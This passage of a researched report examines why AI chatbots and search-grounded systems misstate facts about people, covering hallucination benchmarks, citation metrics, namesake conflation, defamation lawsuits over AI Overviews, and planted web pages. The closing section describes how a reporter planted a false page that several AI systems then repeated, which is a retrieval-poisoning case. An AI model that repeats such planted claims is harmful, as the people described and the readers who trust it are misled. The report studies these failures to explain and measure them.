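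The same system card states that Mythos 5.1 hallucinates less than earlier models, but this result comes from a different test, which covers misreporting the contents of files, search results or a user's earlier messages. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, also distinguishes these input hallucinations from factual ones. The Mythos Preview card also used SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, as a closed-book test. A model can become more faithful to documents while guessing more often from memory, so a general claim that it "hallucinates less" may not apply to a question about a person.

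Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so the results for 5.1 are one version old. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the 5.2 system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### From general questions to people

These general tests are indirect evidence about how models answer questions about people. A model can answer few questions about obscure people correctly, so how often it declines the rest matters more than its accuracy. Suppose it can correctly answer only 10 of 100 questions about town councillors. With a hallucination rate of 90%, it would answer 81 of the other 90 wrongly and decline 9. With Grok 4's rate of 64%, it would answer about 58 wrongly and decline 32. A model that scores far better on the index could therefore fabricate more about obscure people than one that scores worse.

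This assumes that the rate is the same across different kinds of questions, and it probably isn't. For most of the questions Mythos 5.1 gets wrong on AA-Omniscience, it can be expected to know the subject but not the particular fact. These are more like questions about a minor public figure than questions about a stranger, whose unfamiliar name can itself lead a model to decline, as it did with Haiku. Two models' hallucination rates also aren't strictly comparable, because each is measured on the questions that model didn't answer correctly, and a stronger model misses different questions.

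The results about people don't follow the general rankings. *AA-Omniscience* lists Grok 4 among the models with both higher knowledge and higher reliability, but it made nine errors about Monperrus. GPT-5 had the higher hallucination rate on the general test but made no errors about Monperrus. A good general score therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate biography, though one biography is too little evidence to show that GPT-5 is safer with people.

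A low knowledge score may also matter less when a model can use search. *AA-Omniscience* identifies a group of models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, that know relatively little but seldom guess, and it suggests using them with external tools. When a model declines because it doesn't know somebody, the system can use that as a signal to run a search, but it gets no such signal when the model confidently invents an answer.

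## How does retrieval tie a claim about a person to a source?

A system with a search tool doesn't have to rely on what the model learned in training, but it has to get several steps right for its answer to match what is on the web. Suppose a user asks, "Who is Ruth Calloway, the councillor in Harnsey?" (Calloway and Harnsey are invented.) In this example, the web has two useful pages about her, a profile on the council's website and an article in the local newspaper.

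### From a question to a cited answer

The system first decides whether to search. Some products search for every question, while others let the model choose, and a model that wrongly treats Calloway's name as familiar may answer from parametric memory. A search can also fail to happen without anyone noticing. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four commercial models to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers in European cities, with web search switched on. The first 600 calls to OpenAI's model turned out to have gone through an interface that doesn't support search, so Żatuchin had to repeat them. Even after that correction, 41 of the 2,400 replies answered without citing any source. (Another 136 had no citations because the model only asked which Dublin, Warsaw or Amsterdam the user meant.)

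If the system searches, the model turns the question into search terms. A query for "Ruth Calloway" alone omits the town, which distinguishes her from other people with that name. A query for "Ruth Calloway Labour councillor" adds a party that the user never mentioned and may favour pages that fit the guess.

The search engine then ranks pages by how well they match, and the system keeps the top few. A page about the wrong place can rank highly. When Żatuchin's prompts asked about Warsaw, 4.7% of the citations led to local businesses in Warsaw, Indiana. A page about the wrong person does more damage because later steps build on it. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), which tested an agent that compiles dossiers on scholars, points out that one wrong profile page affects every publication and grant listed after it. Users also may not see the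 pages the system had to choose from. WashU (2026) reports that 29.8% of the domains cited by AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google places above its search results, did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search.

Web pages can be long, so the system usually selects passages for the model to read. The passage "She joined the council in 2015" can mislead the model if the previous sentence, which showed that "she" was another councillor, has been cut. A model can also overlook what is on the page. Someone asked Google what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The AI Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him among its 165 inductees, but replied that there was no record of his induction. The New York Times reported this example in an article that The Star reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*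 (2026). An outsider can't tell whether the model misread the list or never received that part of the page.

The model then writes its answer one word at a time, with the passages in its prompt. The passages make the right words more likely, but the model still draws on its parametric memory, and nothing in this procedure stops it from adding a plausible birthplace for Calloway. It can also get one detail right and a closely related one wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the correct age at death for Dick Drago, a former baseball player, but the wrong date.

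Next, the system attaches citations. The model may write them as it goes, or a separate program may match finished sentences to passages. Either way, a citation can link to a page that doesn't contain the claim. Some systems therefore use another model to finally compare each claim with the cited passage and remove those that fail. That model can also pass an invented claim or reject a well-supported one.

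### Checking a biography claim by claim

Researchers developed the best-known method for this kind of check on biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information each, and checked every one against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. If a response *y* contains the atomic facts *A<sub>y</sub>* and the knowledge source is *C*, its score is the share of facts that the source supports:

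$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}\,[\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,] .$$

A model's FActScore is the average over all the responses in which it did not abstain.

Suppose the answer about Calloway has four sentences containing ten atomic facts. The table compares each fact with the council's page and the newspaper article.

| Sentence | Pages cited | Atomic fact | Supported | True |
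|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Council, newspaper | Calloway is a Harnsey councillor | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | | She is a Liberal Democrat | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Council | She joined the council in May 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | | She chairs the planning committee | Yes | No |
| 3 | Newspaper | She used to teach chemistry | No | No |
| 3 | | She taught at Harnsey High School | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | | She taught for twelve years | No | No |
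| 4 | Newspaper | She comes from Leeds | No | No |
| 4 | | She studied at Durham University | No | Yes |
| 4 | | She founded the town's repair café | Yes | Yes |

The two pages support six of the ten facts, so the score is 60%. Six of the ten are true, but not the same six. The council's page still lists Calloway as chair of the planning committee, although she gave up the post last month, so that claim is supported but false. She did study at Durham, but neither page mentions it, which makes that claim true but unsupported. The model got her subject wrong even though the article gives it as physics, and it made up the twelve years and Leeds.

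Both mismatches occur in real biographies. Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, wrote that the film *Kick* won the Indian film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for debut directors. A sentence on Wikipedia supports this, but it is wrong, and a table there correctly lists only one award. Perplexity also wrote that Zamfir Arbore, a Romanian writer, had been on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's page on the newspaper confirms this, but Arbore's page doesn't mention it, and the person checking the claim marked it as unsupported.

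The score gives every fact equal weight, so an invented criminal conviction would lower it no more than a wrong school subject. Like Monperrus's count of errors, it also doesn't penalize omissions or abstentions, so Min and colleagues recommend also reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts.

In 2023, researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, and paid freelancers to check each fact. The last column of this table is calculated from the study's published averages.

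| System | Abstained | FActScore | Score without irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 42.5% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 58.3% | 65% |
| Perplexity, with search | 9.3% | 71.5% | 85% |

Perplexity could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. More than half of its shortfall came from irrelevant facts, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. The rest came from unsupported claims. Researchers examined 30 of these claims and found that 13 each contradicted a single sentence on Wikipedia. In one case, Perplexity wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was named Pitcher of the Year, when he was actually named Pitcher of the Week.

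All three systems did worse on people who appear rarely in training text. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. Perplexity's score fell by half, even though it uses search. Its citations did not indicate accuracy either, since it gave them for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

Newer models have replaced all three systems, so these scores are out of date, but the method remains in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) adds a step that groups the facts by person before checking them, to catch biographies that merge people with the same name. The Biography test that Chen and colleagues used to evaluate their reward also counts supported claims. Recent audits of search products apply the same idea, but check claims against the pages each product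 cites instead of Wikipedia.

### Citation precision and recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures for checking an answer against its own citations. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement beside them.

They treated each sentence as one statement. In the answer about Calloway, the council's page fully supports sentences 1 and 2, but the newspaper article supports only parts of sentences 3 and 4. Citation recall is therefore 2/4, or 50%. Only two of the five citations, both to the council's page, count towards precision, which is 2/5, or 40%. The newspaper citation in sentence 1 doesn't count because the article confirms that Calloway is a councillor but doesn't give her party, and the council's page already supports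 the whole sentence.

A citation that only partly supports a sentence still counts if the sentence needs it. For example, if one page links cycling to a healthier heart and another links it to lower cholesterol, both citations count for a sentence that makes both claims. Measuring precision also discourages a system from raising its recall by citing dozens of pages for everything.

Liu and colleagues tested four search chatbots in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have lower citation precision, with a correlation of −0.96. The researchers suggest this is because some systems copied closely from their sources, and copied text is easy to support but often doesn't answer the question well. A reader therefore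 can't judge the citations by how good the answer seems.

### Why search does not stop invention

The New York Times published its analysis of Google's AI Overviews in April 2026. Oumi, a start-up that makes claim-checking models, had searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA. GPT-5 checked whether each overview was correct, and Oumi's own model checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. According to The Star's reprint, accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025, with Gemini 2, to 91% in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. But more than half of the correct answers in February linked to pages that didn't completely support them.

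Oumi could check whether an AI Overview had support in its sources only where it could trace every citation to an exact passage (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*).

| Overviews checked | Correct, all claims supported | Correct, some claim unsupported | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, 1,609 questions | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Gemini 2, 158 questions | 52% | 37% | 11% |
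| Gemini 3, same 158 questions | 38% | 56% | 6% |

Webb's breakdown shows that the increase from 37% to 56% was measured across all overviews, although the Times presented it as a share of correct answers. Among correct answers, the increase was from about 42% to 60%. This increase is based on only 158 questions, but a change that large is unlikely to be chance.

An overview counts as correct if it answers the question, even if it adds claims that nobody has verified. In the larger sample, the cited passages supported 67% of all claims. The rest may be true, but a user couldn't confirm them by following the links.

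Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for, and its spokesperson said the study had "serious holes". Errors in the benchmark's answers could distort the accuracy figure but would hardly affect the finding about support, which comes from comparing each overview with its own links. Webb also notes that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version differ by no more than about three points.

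The objection about typical searches is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model had failed. Ordinary searches are probably easier, so their error rate should be lower. But questions about little-known people are also hard, so SimpleQA may be a reasonable comparison for them.

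Using one AI model to grade another adds uncertainty. Oumi checked its model's judgements by hand on 25 correct overviews and found few mistakes, but that is a small sample. A bigger problem is that Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so a claim supported elsewhere on the same page could have counted as unsupported.

Other audits have produced very different rates. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026. They compared 98,020 claims from the overviews with the cited pages and found that 11% were unsupported or contradicted. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used an Oumi model to judge answers to medical questions and found that 52.9% of the cited statements that could be scored were unsupported. The topics and checking methods differ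 too much for any of these figures to serve as a general rate for AI Overviews. None of the audits focused on people, and trending topics usually get far more coverage than a town councillor does.

Search appears to improve accuracy. Google's analysis found that Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time, and the company says AI Overviews are more accurate than the model working alone. If that test is comparable with Oumi's, search removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. However, an invented claim beside a link may be more convincing than one without a source.

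In *Murray v. Alphabet*, which moved to a US federal court in May 2026, a Utah man alleges that an AI Overview falsely associated him with sex crimes. According to *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he claims that the accusations appeared only in the overview, so Google's system composed them rather than repeating someone else's falsehood. He also alleges that strangers and relatives confronted him and that he lost clients. These are allegations in a complaint, not court findings. If they are accurate, finding more reliable pages might not have helped, but checking each claim against the cited pages could have caught the accusations.

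A German court has accepted a similar argument from a company. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted a publishing house an interim injunction against Google after an AI Overview wrongly accused the publisher of running subscription scams. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it contained assertions found nowhere in the cited pages. The court also rejected the defence that users could check the answer for themselves.

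### Which pages lead a model to name someone

Retrieval also affects which people a system mentions. In July 2026, Żatuchin gave four search-grounded models 120 prompts, such as "Who's the best real estate agent in Warsaw?", and ran each prompt five times per model. The models named an individual in at least 25.8% of replies. The rate ranged from 9.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 38.0% for Grok 4.5, and it was much lower for insurance brokers than for estate agents or car dealers.

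Replies that named someone cited a different mix of pages than other replies did, but not more pages. The table shows the share of citations that went to each type of page.

| Type of page | Replies that named a person | Replies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The individual's own site | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Portals for the trade, such as property listings | 11.0% | 6.8% |
| Company websites | 44.1% | 45.5% |

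Social networks made up a slightly smaller share when a reply named someone. The result for company websites reversed Żatuchin's original finding that employer-owned pages made naming more likely. That finding came from a program that labelled any site it didn't recognise, including Reddit, as an employer's page.

The study doesn't show that personal sites and portals cause models to name people, because a model might choose a name first and then look up that person's site. Żatuchin sells services that measure how visible people and companies are to AI systems, although the corrected result removed a claim that would have helped sell those services.

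Żatuchin collected the names of 939 professionals in these trades from LinkedIn, and the models named only 26 of them, so having a public profile was rarely enough to be named. The study didn't test whether the models' claims about anyone were true. A personal site can help a system find the right person, but that person also controls its content, so citing it doesn't independently confirm a claim.

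## What goes wrong when sources describe someone else with the same name?

Suppose a better-known Ruth Calloway, a solicitor in another county, went to prison for fraud in 2011 after a trial that made national news. A search for the councillor may return pages about both women, and a model that treats the two as the same person could write that Calloway joined Harnsey council in 2019 after serving a sentence for fraud. That claim is false for both women, even though an accurate page supports each part of it.

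Namesake conflation is the error of attributing one person's facts to another who shares the name or appears in the same document. Forrester (2026) calls it entity conflation in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. It differs from fabrication because the facts have a basis in the sources.

A model can mix people up in two ways. A search may return pages about different people with the same name, as with the two Calloways. Or a single page may mention several people, and the model attaches a fact to the wrong one. A report on the fraud trial would name the defendant, the judge, some witnesses and the journalist who wrote it, and their names need not be similar. Adding "Harnsey" to the query helps separate the two Calloways, but it doesn't stop the model from confusing the judge with someone else in the trial report, because that report is a relevant page about her.

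### Why the less famous person loses

Suppose 95% of the pages carrying a name are about a famous solicitor and the rest are about a less famous councillor. If a system draws five of these pages independently at random, all five will be about the solicitor about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). In most of the remaining cases, exactly one page will be about the councillor. All five will be about the councillor only about once in three million draws. A user who wants the councillor will therefore usually get pages about only the solicitor, and otherwise almost always a mixture.

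Real search engines rank pages instead of drawing them at random. If a ranking favours pages with many visitors and links, the councillor's pages may never reach the top five, however often someone searches. Adding words that identify her helps, and a search for "Ruth Calloway Harnsey" could fill the top five with pages about her even if they make up only 5% of the total. Websites also copy one another, so five results about the solicitor may all repeat the same news-agency story. The 77% illustrates how much unequal coverage can affect an answer, but it doesn't predict what a given search engine will return.

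Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, tested whether identifying details in a question are enough for search programs to find the right Wikipedia entry. Their benchmark, AmbER, uses entries that share a name, and every question contains enough detail to show which entry it is about. For example, "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" is about a trombonist, not the US president. The part about people has 2,093 shared names and 5,942 questions. The researchers used Wikipedia page views to identify the most popular person with each name, then ran four search programs.

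| Search program | Right page ranked first: most popular bearer | Right page ranked first: others | Namesake's page above the right one: most popular bearer | Namesake's page above the right one: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28% | 7% | 28% | 76% |
| DPR | 20% | 8% | 3% | 27% |
| BLINK | 41% | 25% | 4% | 28% |
| Bootleg | 77% | 59% | 4% | 29% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that retrievers are about twice as likely to err on the less popular bearers of a name. This roughly fits the results for Bootleg, the best of the four retrievers, whose first page was wrong 41% of the time for less popular bearers and 23% of the time for the most popular. The difference is larger for one mistake, ranking a namesake's page above the right one, which was about three to ten times as common for the less popular bearers.

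The gap also grew with the difference in popularity. It appeared even in TF-IDF, which only compares words and uses no information about who is famous. The researchers suggest this is because famous people have longer Wikipedia pages, which repeat the search terms more often. The questions were answerable, since volunteers choosing among three pages picked the right one every time when the question was about a person, while the best program got 80% on the same task.

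Once a model had the right page, the person's fame hardly affected its answers. On one task about people, a model given the right page scored 85.0 for the most popular person with each name and 83.5 for the others. When given the twenty pages that BLINK ranked highest, it scored 38.2 and 32.6. These search programs are old, and commercial search engines are far better. But Wikipedia is unusually easy to search because each person in the test had their own page, whereas a councillor may appear only in passing on pages about something else.

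### What a model writes from mixed pages

In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested how models write answers when they don't have to search, by giving them an accurate page about each subject that shares a name. They generated 36,098 questions from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a title. The questions cover places and organisations as well as people. One question is when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate, and its documents describe both Felix Grundy, who served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy, who served from 1929 to 1930.

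The table shows how often GPT-4 gave each of the five types of answer, first with only an instruction and then with two worked examples in the prompt. The middle column is calculated from the published changes.

| Type of answer | For Senator Grundy | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Both full names, each with the right dates | 39% | 59% |
| Partial | Felix Grundy, 1829 to 1838 | 25% | 24% |
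| Ambiguous | "Senator Grundy", 1829 to 1838 | 12% | 3% |
| Merged | "Senator Grundy", both sets of dates | 21% | 13% |
| No answer | Declines | 3% | 1% |

Llama 2 7B merged two senators named Grundy, writing that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. Without worked examples, all five models in the study merged people or things in 19–23% of their answers. They usually found the right answer when given only one of the relevant pages, so their difficulty was keeping several pages apart.

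An answer that covers everyone with the same name isn't always the most useful one. Somebody who asks about Michael Jordan probably doesn't want to read about the mycologist, and Lee and colleagues accept that an answer about the likeliest person can be better than none. But when two people are both little known, neither may be the likelier subject, and if the answer doesn't say which of them it describes, the user has no way to notice a mistake.

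For AmbigBio, the test in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, models wrote a whole biography for each of 500 names. Each name is shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. A search program fetched five short passages per name, which covered an average of 2.2 of those people. The models had to use only those passages and cite them.

Llama 2 13B generated a biography of Dick Hanley that gave his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure. Wikipedia supports each date for someone named Dick Hanley, so claim-by-claim checking passes both, and the biography scores 100% on FActScore. Checking the citations can also miss that the sources describe different people.

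The researchers' corrected score, D-FActScore, first sorts the facts into groups. Two facts belong together if a reader who knew nothing else would think they were about the same person. The checker then finds the real person who best fits each group and accepts only facts that this person's page supports:

$$f_D(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{j}\;\sum_{a \in A_{y,j}} \mathbb{1}\,[\,a \text{ is supported by } C_j\,] .$$

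This is the FActScore formula with the facts split into groups *A<sub>y,j</sub>*, each checked only against *C<sub>j</sub>*, the page of the person matched to that group. The facts about Dick Hanley form one group, so they can be checked against either the swimmer's page or the footballer's page, but not both. Paid annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | Corrected score | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
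|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate account of each person, whereas Llama combined facts from several people into what looked like one biography. Llama beat Tulu on the ordinary score, FActScore, because it copied more sentences from the passages, but it did worse on the corrected score. A developer choosing between Llama and Tulu by FActScore would therefore have picked the model more likely to merge people. Model size made little difference. When a program did the grading, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored less than half a point higher than the one with 13 billion.

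When the models wrote about only one of several people in the passages, they chose the most popular on Wikipedia 45–55% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. So in these two tests, the bias towards famous people came from the search, not the writing. Newer models may be less neutral. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that 22 models tended to choose a famous wrong answer over a less famous right one in multiple-choice questions. One model chose Marguerite of Valois when the answer was Marie de' Medici. This is only indirect evidence because the two women weren't namesakes.

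Other recent work covers narrower parts of the problem than AmbigDocs and AmbigBio, which used models that are now very old. In *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), five models judged whether records from the Mongol world referred to the same person. When given only the names, every model failed on all five pairs of different people with identical names. This result reflects the limits of names more than those of the models, because identical names contain nothing to tell people apart. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) gives an example of a system merging two women called Eleonora Gonzaga, although they lived a century apart and comparing dates would have separated them.

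### When the other person is a criminal

Confusing two people with the same name does little damage if the only error is a year of birth, but it can also attribute one person's crimes to the other, and crimes are among the most widely reported facts about otherwise obscure people. In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by Ashley MacIsaac, an award-winning Canadian fiddler, after seeing a Google AI Overview about him. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that he filed a lawsuit in Ontario the following February, alleging that the overview said he had convictions for sexual assault, luring a child online and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry.

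MacIsaac is seeking at least 1.5 million Canadian dollars. No court has tested his claims, and Google had not filed a response at the time of that report. Its spokesperson had said in December that the company uses cases where overviews misinterpret web content to improve its systems. The First Nation apologised to MacIsaac, and mxdwn's *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy* (2026) quotes it as writing that an AI-assisted search had "mistakenly associated you with offences unrelated to you". That suggests a mix-up with another man's record, but it doesn't identify the man. Only the pages that the overview drew on could rule out that it invented the offences.

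In *Keene v. Google*, a case in a federal court in Illinois, the likelier source of error is a single page that mentions several people. The television series *Black Bird* dramatises former FBI operative James Keene's attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises the amended complaint Keene filed on 14 October. The complaint alleges that in May 2025 Google, citing Wikipedia, said he was serving life without parole, and later said he was serving life for the murders of three women. It states that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim.

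Accounts of Keene's life have to describe the other prisoner too, so a system could easily attribute that man's prison sentence to Keene, though this is an inference. Keene alleges that Google apologised privately and called the statements an unknown error by its AI platform, which doesn't explain where they came from. He also alleges that an overview again had him serving a life sentence in June 2026, more than a year after he first complained. If so, correcting one answer did not stop a later one from repeating the mistake. His complaint also disputes descriptions of his own past, such as "former drug-dealing kingpin", which would be a different kind of error. In September, the judge let part of the case proceed, but nothing in it has been proven.

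Martin Bernklau's case shows that a model can confuse two people who have nothing in common. Bernklau is a German journalist who reported on criminal trials for many years. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, including child abuse, apparently because his byline appeared on the reports, close to the details of the offences. Judges, lawyers, expert witnesses and victims face the same risk, because their names also appear mostly beside other people's crimes.

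The Munich injunction of 28 May 2026 concerns companies, but the published judgment, LG München I (2026), shows unusually clearly how such an error arises. One of the two publishers that sued Google trades as Verlagshaus24. One of the overviews that accused it of scams said it was "also known as" Medienverlag24, a separate business with a similar name. None of the linked pages connected the two businesses, and the first source listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention either plaintiff.

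The court noted that Google could have compared the overview with the pages behind it. That would have shown that no page supported the words "also known as". It might not have exposed a merged biography like Dick Hanley's, in which each claim is supported by a page. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the other business, so the system could distinguish the two once it had the relevant information.

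The ruling is not final. Xpert.Digital quotes a statement that Google disagrees with it and plans to appeal. The court treated a company's right to its reputation as an extension of the protection that German law gives to individuals. A person could presumably make the same argument, but the court did not have to decide such a case.

### Telling people apart, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to compare each page with what the system already knows about the person, such as an employer, a town or some dates. How much a match is worth depends on how rare the detail is among namesakes. If *m* stands for a matching detail on a page, then

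$$\frac{P(\text{councillor} \mid m)}{P(\text{solicitor} \mid m)} = \frac{P(\text{councillor})}{P(\text{solicitor})} \times \frac{P(m \mid \text{councillor})}{P(m \mid \text{solicitor})} .$$

Suppose again that 5% of the pages about a Ruth Calloway concern the councillor, so the odds start at 1 to 19. If 60% of her pages mention Harnsey and only 0.1% of the solicitor's do, a page that mentions Harnsey has a 97% chance of being about the councillor. If 60% of her pages mention the Liberal Democrats but 10% of the solicitor's do too, a page that mentions the party has only a 24% chance of being about her, because the detail is too common to make up for the difference in fame.

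Matching can go wrong even when the details are good. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) used two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, to judge whether the names in 372 pairs from transport research belonged to the same author. Both were given each author's journals, three paper titles and co-authors' surnames. The models agreed on 42% of the pairs, and both were highly confident of a match for seven. Six of those matches were right, but the seventh merged Jeongheon Kim with Jaeik Kim, two researchers whose shared co-authors outweighed their different given names. Relatives, colleagues and members of the same club will cause similar errors.

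A stricter rule would prevent some of these mergers, but it would also treat some individuals as two people. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) describes both errors in publication records, where Chinese names are especially ambiguous. Merging made one author with the surname Wang appear to publish 11 papers a day. Under the stricter rule, an answer about the councillor would leave out her teaching career if the only page about it used her maiden name. The answer would contain no false claims, but a user might conclude that she had never taught.

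A system can also sort all the pages by person first, then write from one pile at a time. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), a model does something similar before checking a claim. It writes a short report that separates people with similar names, such as three French scientists called Antoine, and gives their dates and fields. This takes extra model calls and delays the answer, and a page in the wrong pile can cause errors in everything written from that pile. Sorting whole pages also can't help with the trial report that names both Bernklau and a defendant, because the system has to work out whom each sentence describes.

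A system can show the user that a name is ambiguous by listing the candidates, as ChatGPT often did in AmbigBio. But the list can include only people whose pages the search found. If all five pages are about the solicitor, the system has one candidate and no sign of another. A list may also show a stranger's conviction to someone who only wanted to know about a councillor, though that is far better than attributing the conviction to her.

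A system can avoid guessing by asking the user which person they mean. *mimeo* (2026), a program that compiles the published work of experts, does this before it gathers any material. It runs one web search and uses a model to check whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks a candidate. If no one is there to answer, the program stops and prints the setting needed to specify the person. Stopping is a sensible default when mixing two people would ruin the whole result, but an automated system that screens thousands of job applicants would stop often, and most often for applicants with common names. Users also don't always know enough to choose, for example when all they have is a sender's name on an envelope.

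A user who knows something about the person can save the system much of this work by including it in the question, as Li and Shi did in NameRank. Some developers have blocked certain names, which also prevents answers about everyone else with the same name.

### Why abstention training misses namesakes

The internal signal that abstention training relies on seems to respond largely to the name. AmbER includes a judoka called Yoko Ono. A model asked about her will probably recognise the name and answer, as Haiku did with Andrej Karpathy's, even though it learned a great deal about a different Yoko Ono and not about her.

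The usual way of labelling training questions would not expose the problem. If a model is asked ten times where Yoko Ono was born, it will answer "Tokyo" every time, and all ten answers will match an answer key based on the artist. The developer then trains the model to answer confidently, even though a user may be asking about a different Yoko Ono. Comparing several answers doesn't reveal the mistake either, because they all agree about the wrong person.

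Adding questions about the judoka with "I don't know" as the target could cause over-refusal, because they would closely resemble questions about the artist that the model should answer. Zhu and colleagues found that such near-identical pairs with opposite labels have this effect. The model also shouldn't learn to abstain when the system has retrieved pages about both women, since it then has enough information to answer if it doesn't confuse them.

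Results from the two benchmarks suggest that training examples should include answers that separate people who share a name, not just questions with ambiguous names. The worked examples in AmbigDocs identified each person with the name and gave the answer for each, and they raised GPT-4's share of complete answers by 20 percentage points. AmbigBio also tried examples with ambiguous names, but their sample answers described only one person, and the corrected scores did not consistently improve. Both experiments put the examples in the prompt. Neither tested whether fine-tuning on such answers would work as well or carry over to people without Wikipedia pages.

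## What goes wrong when sources are stale, satirical or planted?

Even after a model separates the two Ruth Calloways, a page about the right one can be out of date, a joke or a deliberate lie, and citing it accurately doesn't make its claims true.

Little-known people are the easiest targets because a false page about them competes with few others. Suppose 95 honest pages mention the solicitor and two mention the councillor, and somebody publishes one false page about each woman. A system that picks five of the solicitor's 96 pages at random has about a 5% chance of including the false one, and even then the other four are honest. The councillor has only three pages, so the system retrieves the false one every time. If that page describes a bankruptcy that neither honest page mentions, it is the only evidence on the subject, and a system that follows its sources will report the bankruptcy.

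### Planted pages

A planted source is a page that somebody publishes so that search and AI systems will repeat its false claims. In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain planted one about himself. He spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes his account of what followed. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, although Claude wasn't fooled. (Despite Schneier's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, since developers don't retrain them overnight.)

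Although Germain is fairly well known, this question about him was obscure. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line. A well-known person can therefore be as exposed as a town councillor on any subject that nobody else has written about.

He also made up a list of traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched Google for them while talking to him. The AI Overview described Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland and Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, both invented. Models in NameRank almost never appeared to recognise invented people, so a model with good abstention training would probably have declined a closed-book question about Rodriguez, whereas searching produced a false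 biography with a source attached.

This was one reporter's informal test, so it doesn't show how often planted pages succeed, or that Claude generally resists them. The effect also faded. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* reports that when the hot-dog question was asked later, ChatGPT replied that no such ranking was known, and Gemini described Germain's article as satirical. But the BBC had exposed the hoax by then, and a false page about a councillor is unlikely to be exposed in the same way.

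Exposing a false claim can even help it. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival page that put herself first, but it failed. Germain's main explanation is that his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the article made clear it was false.

Fact checks have mixed effects too. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots the same questions before and after publishing its corrections. Grok had attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. It dropped the quotation after the correction appeared but made a new error.

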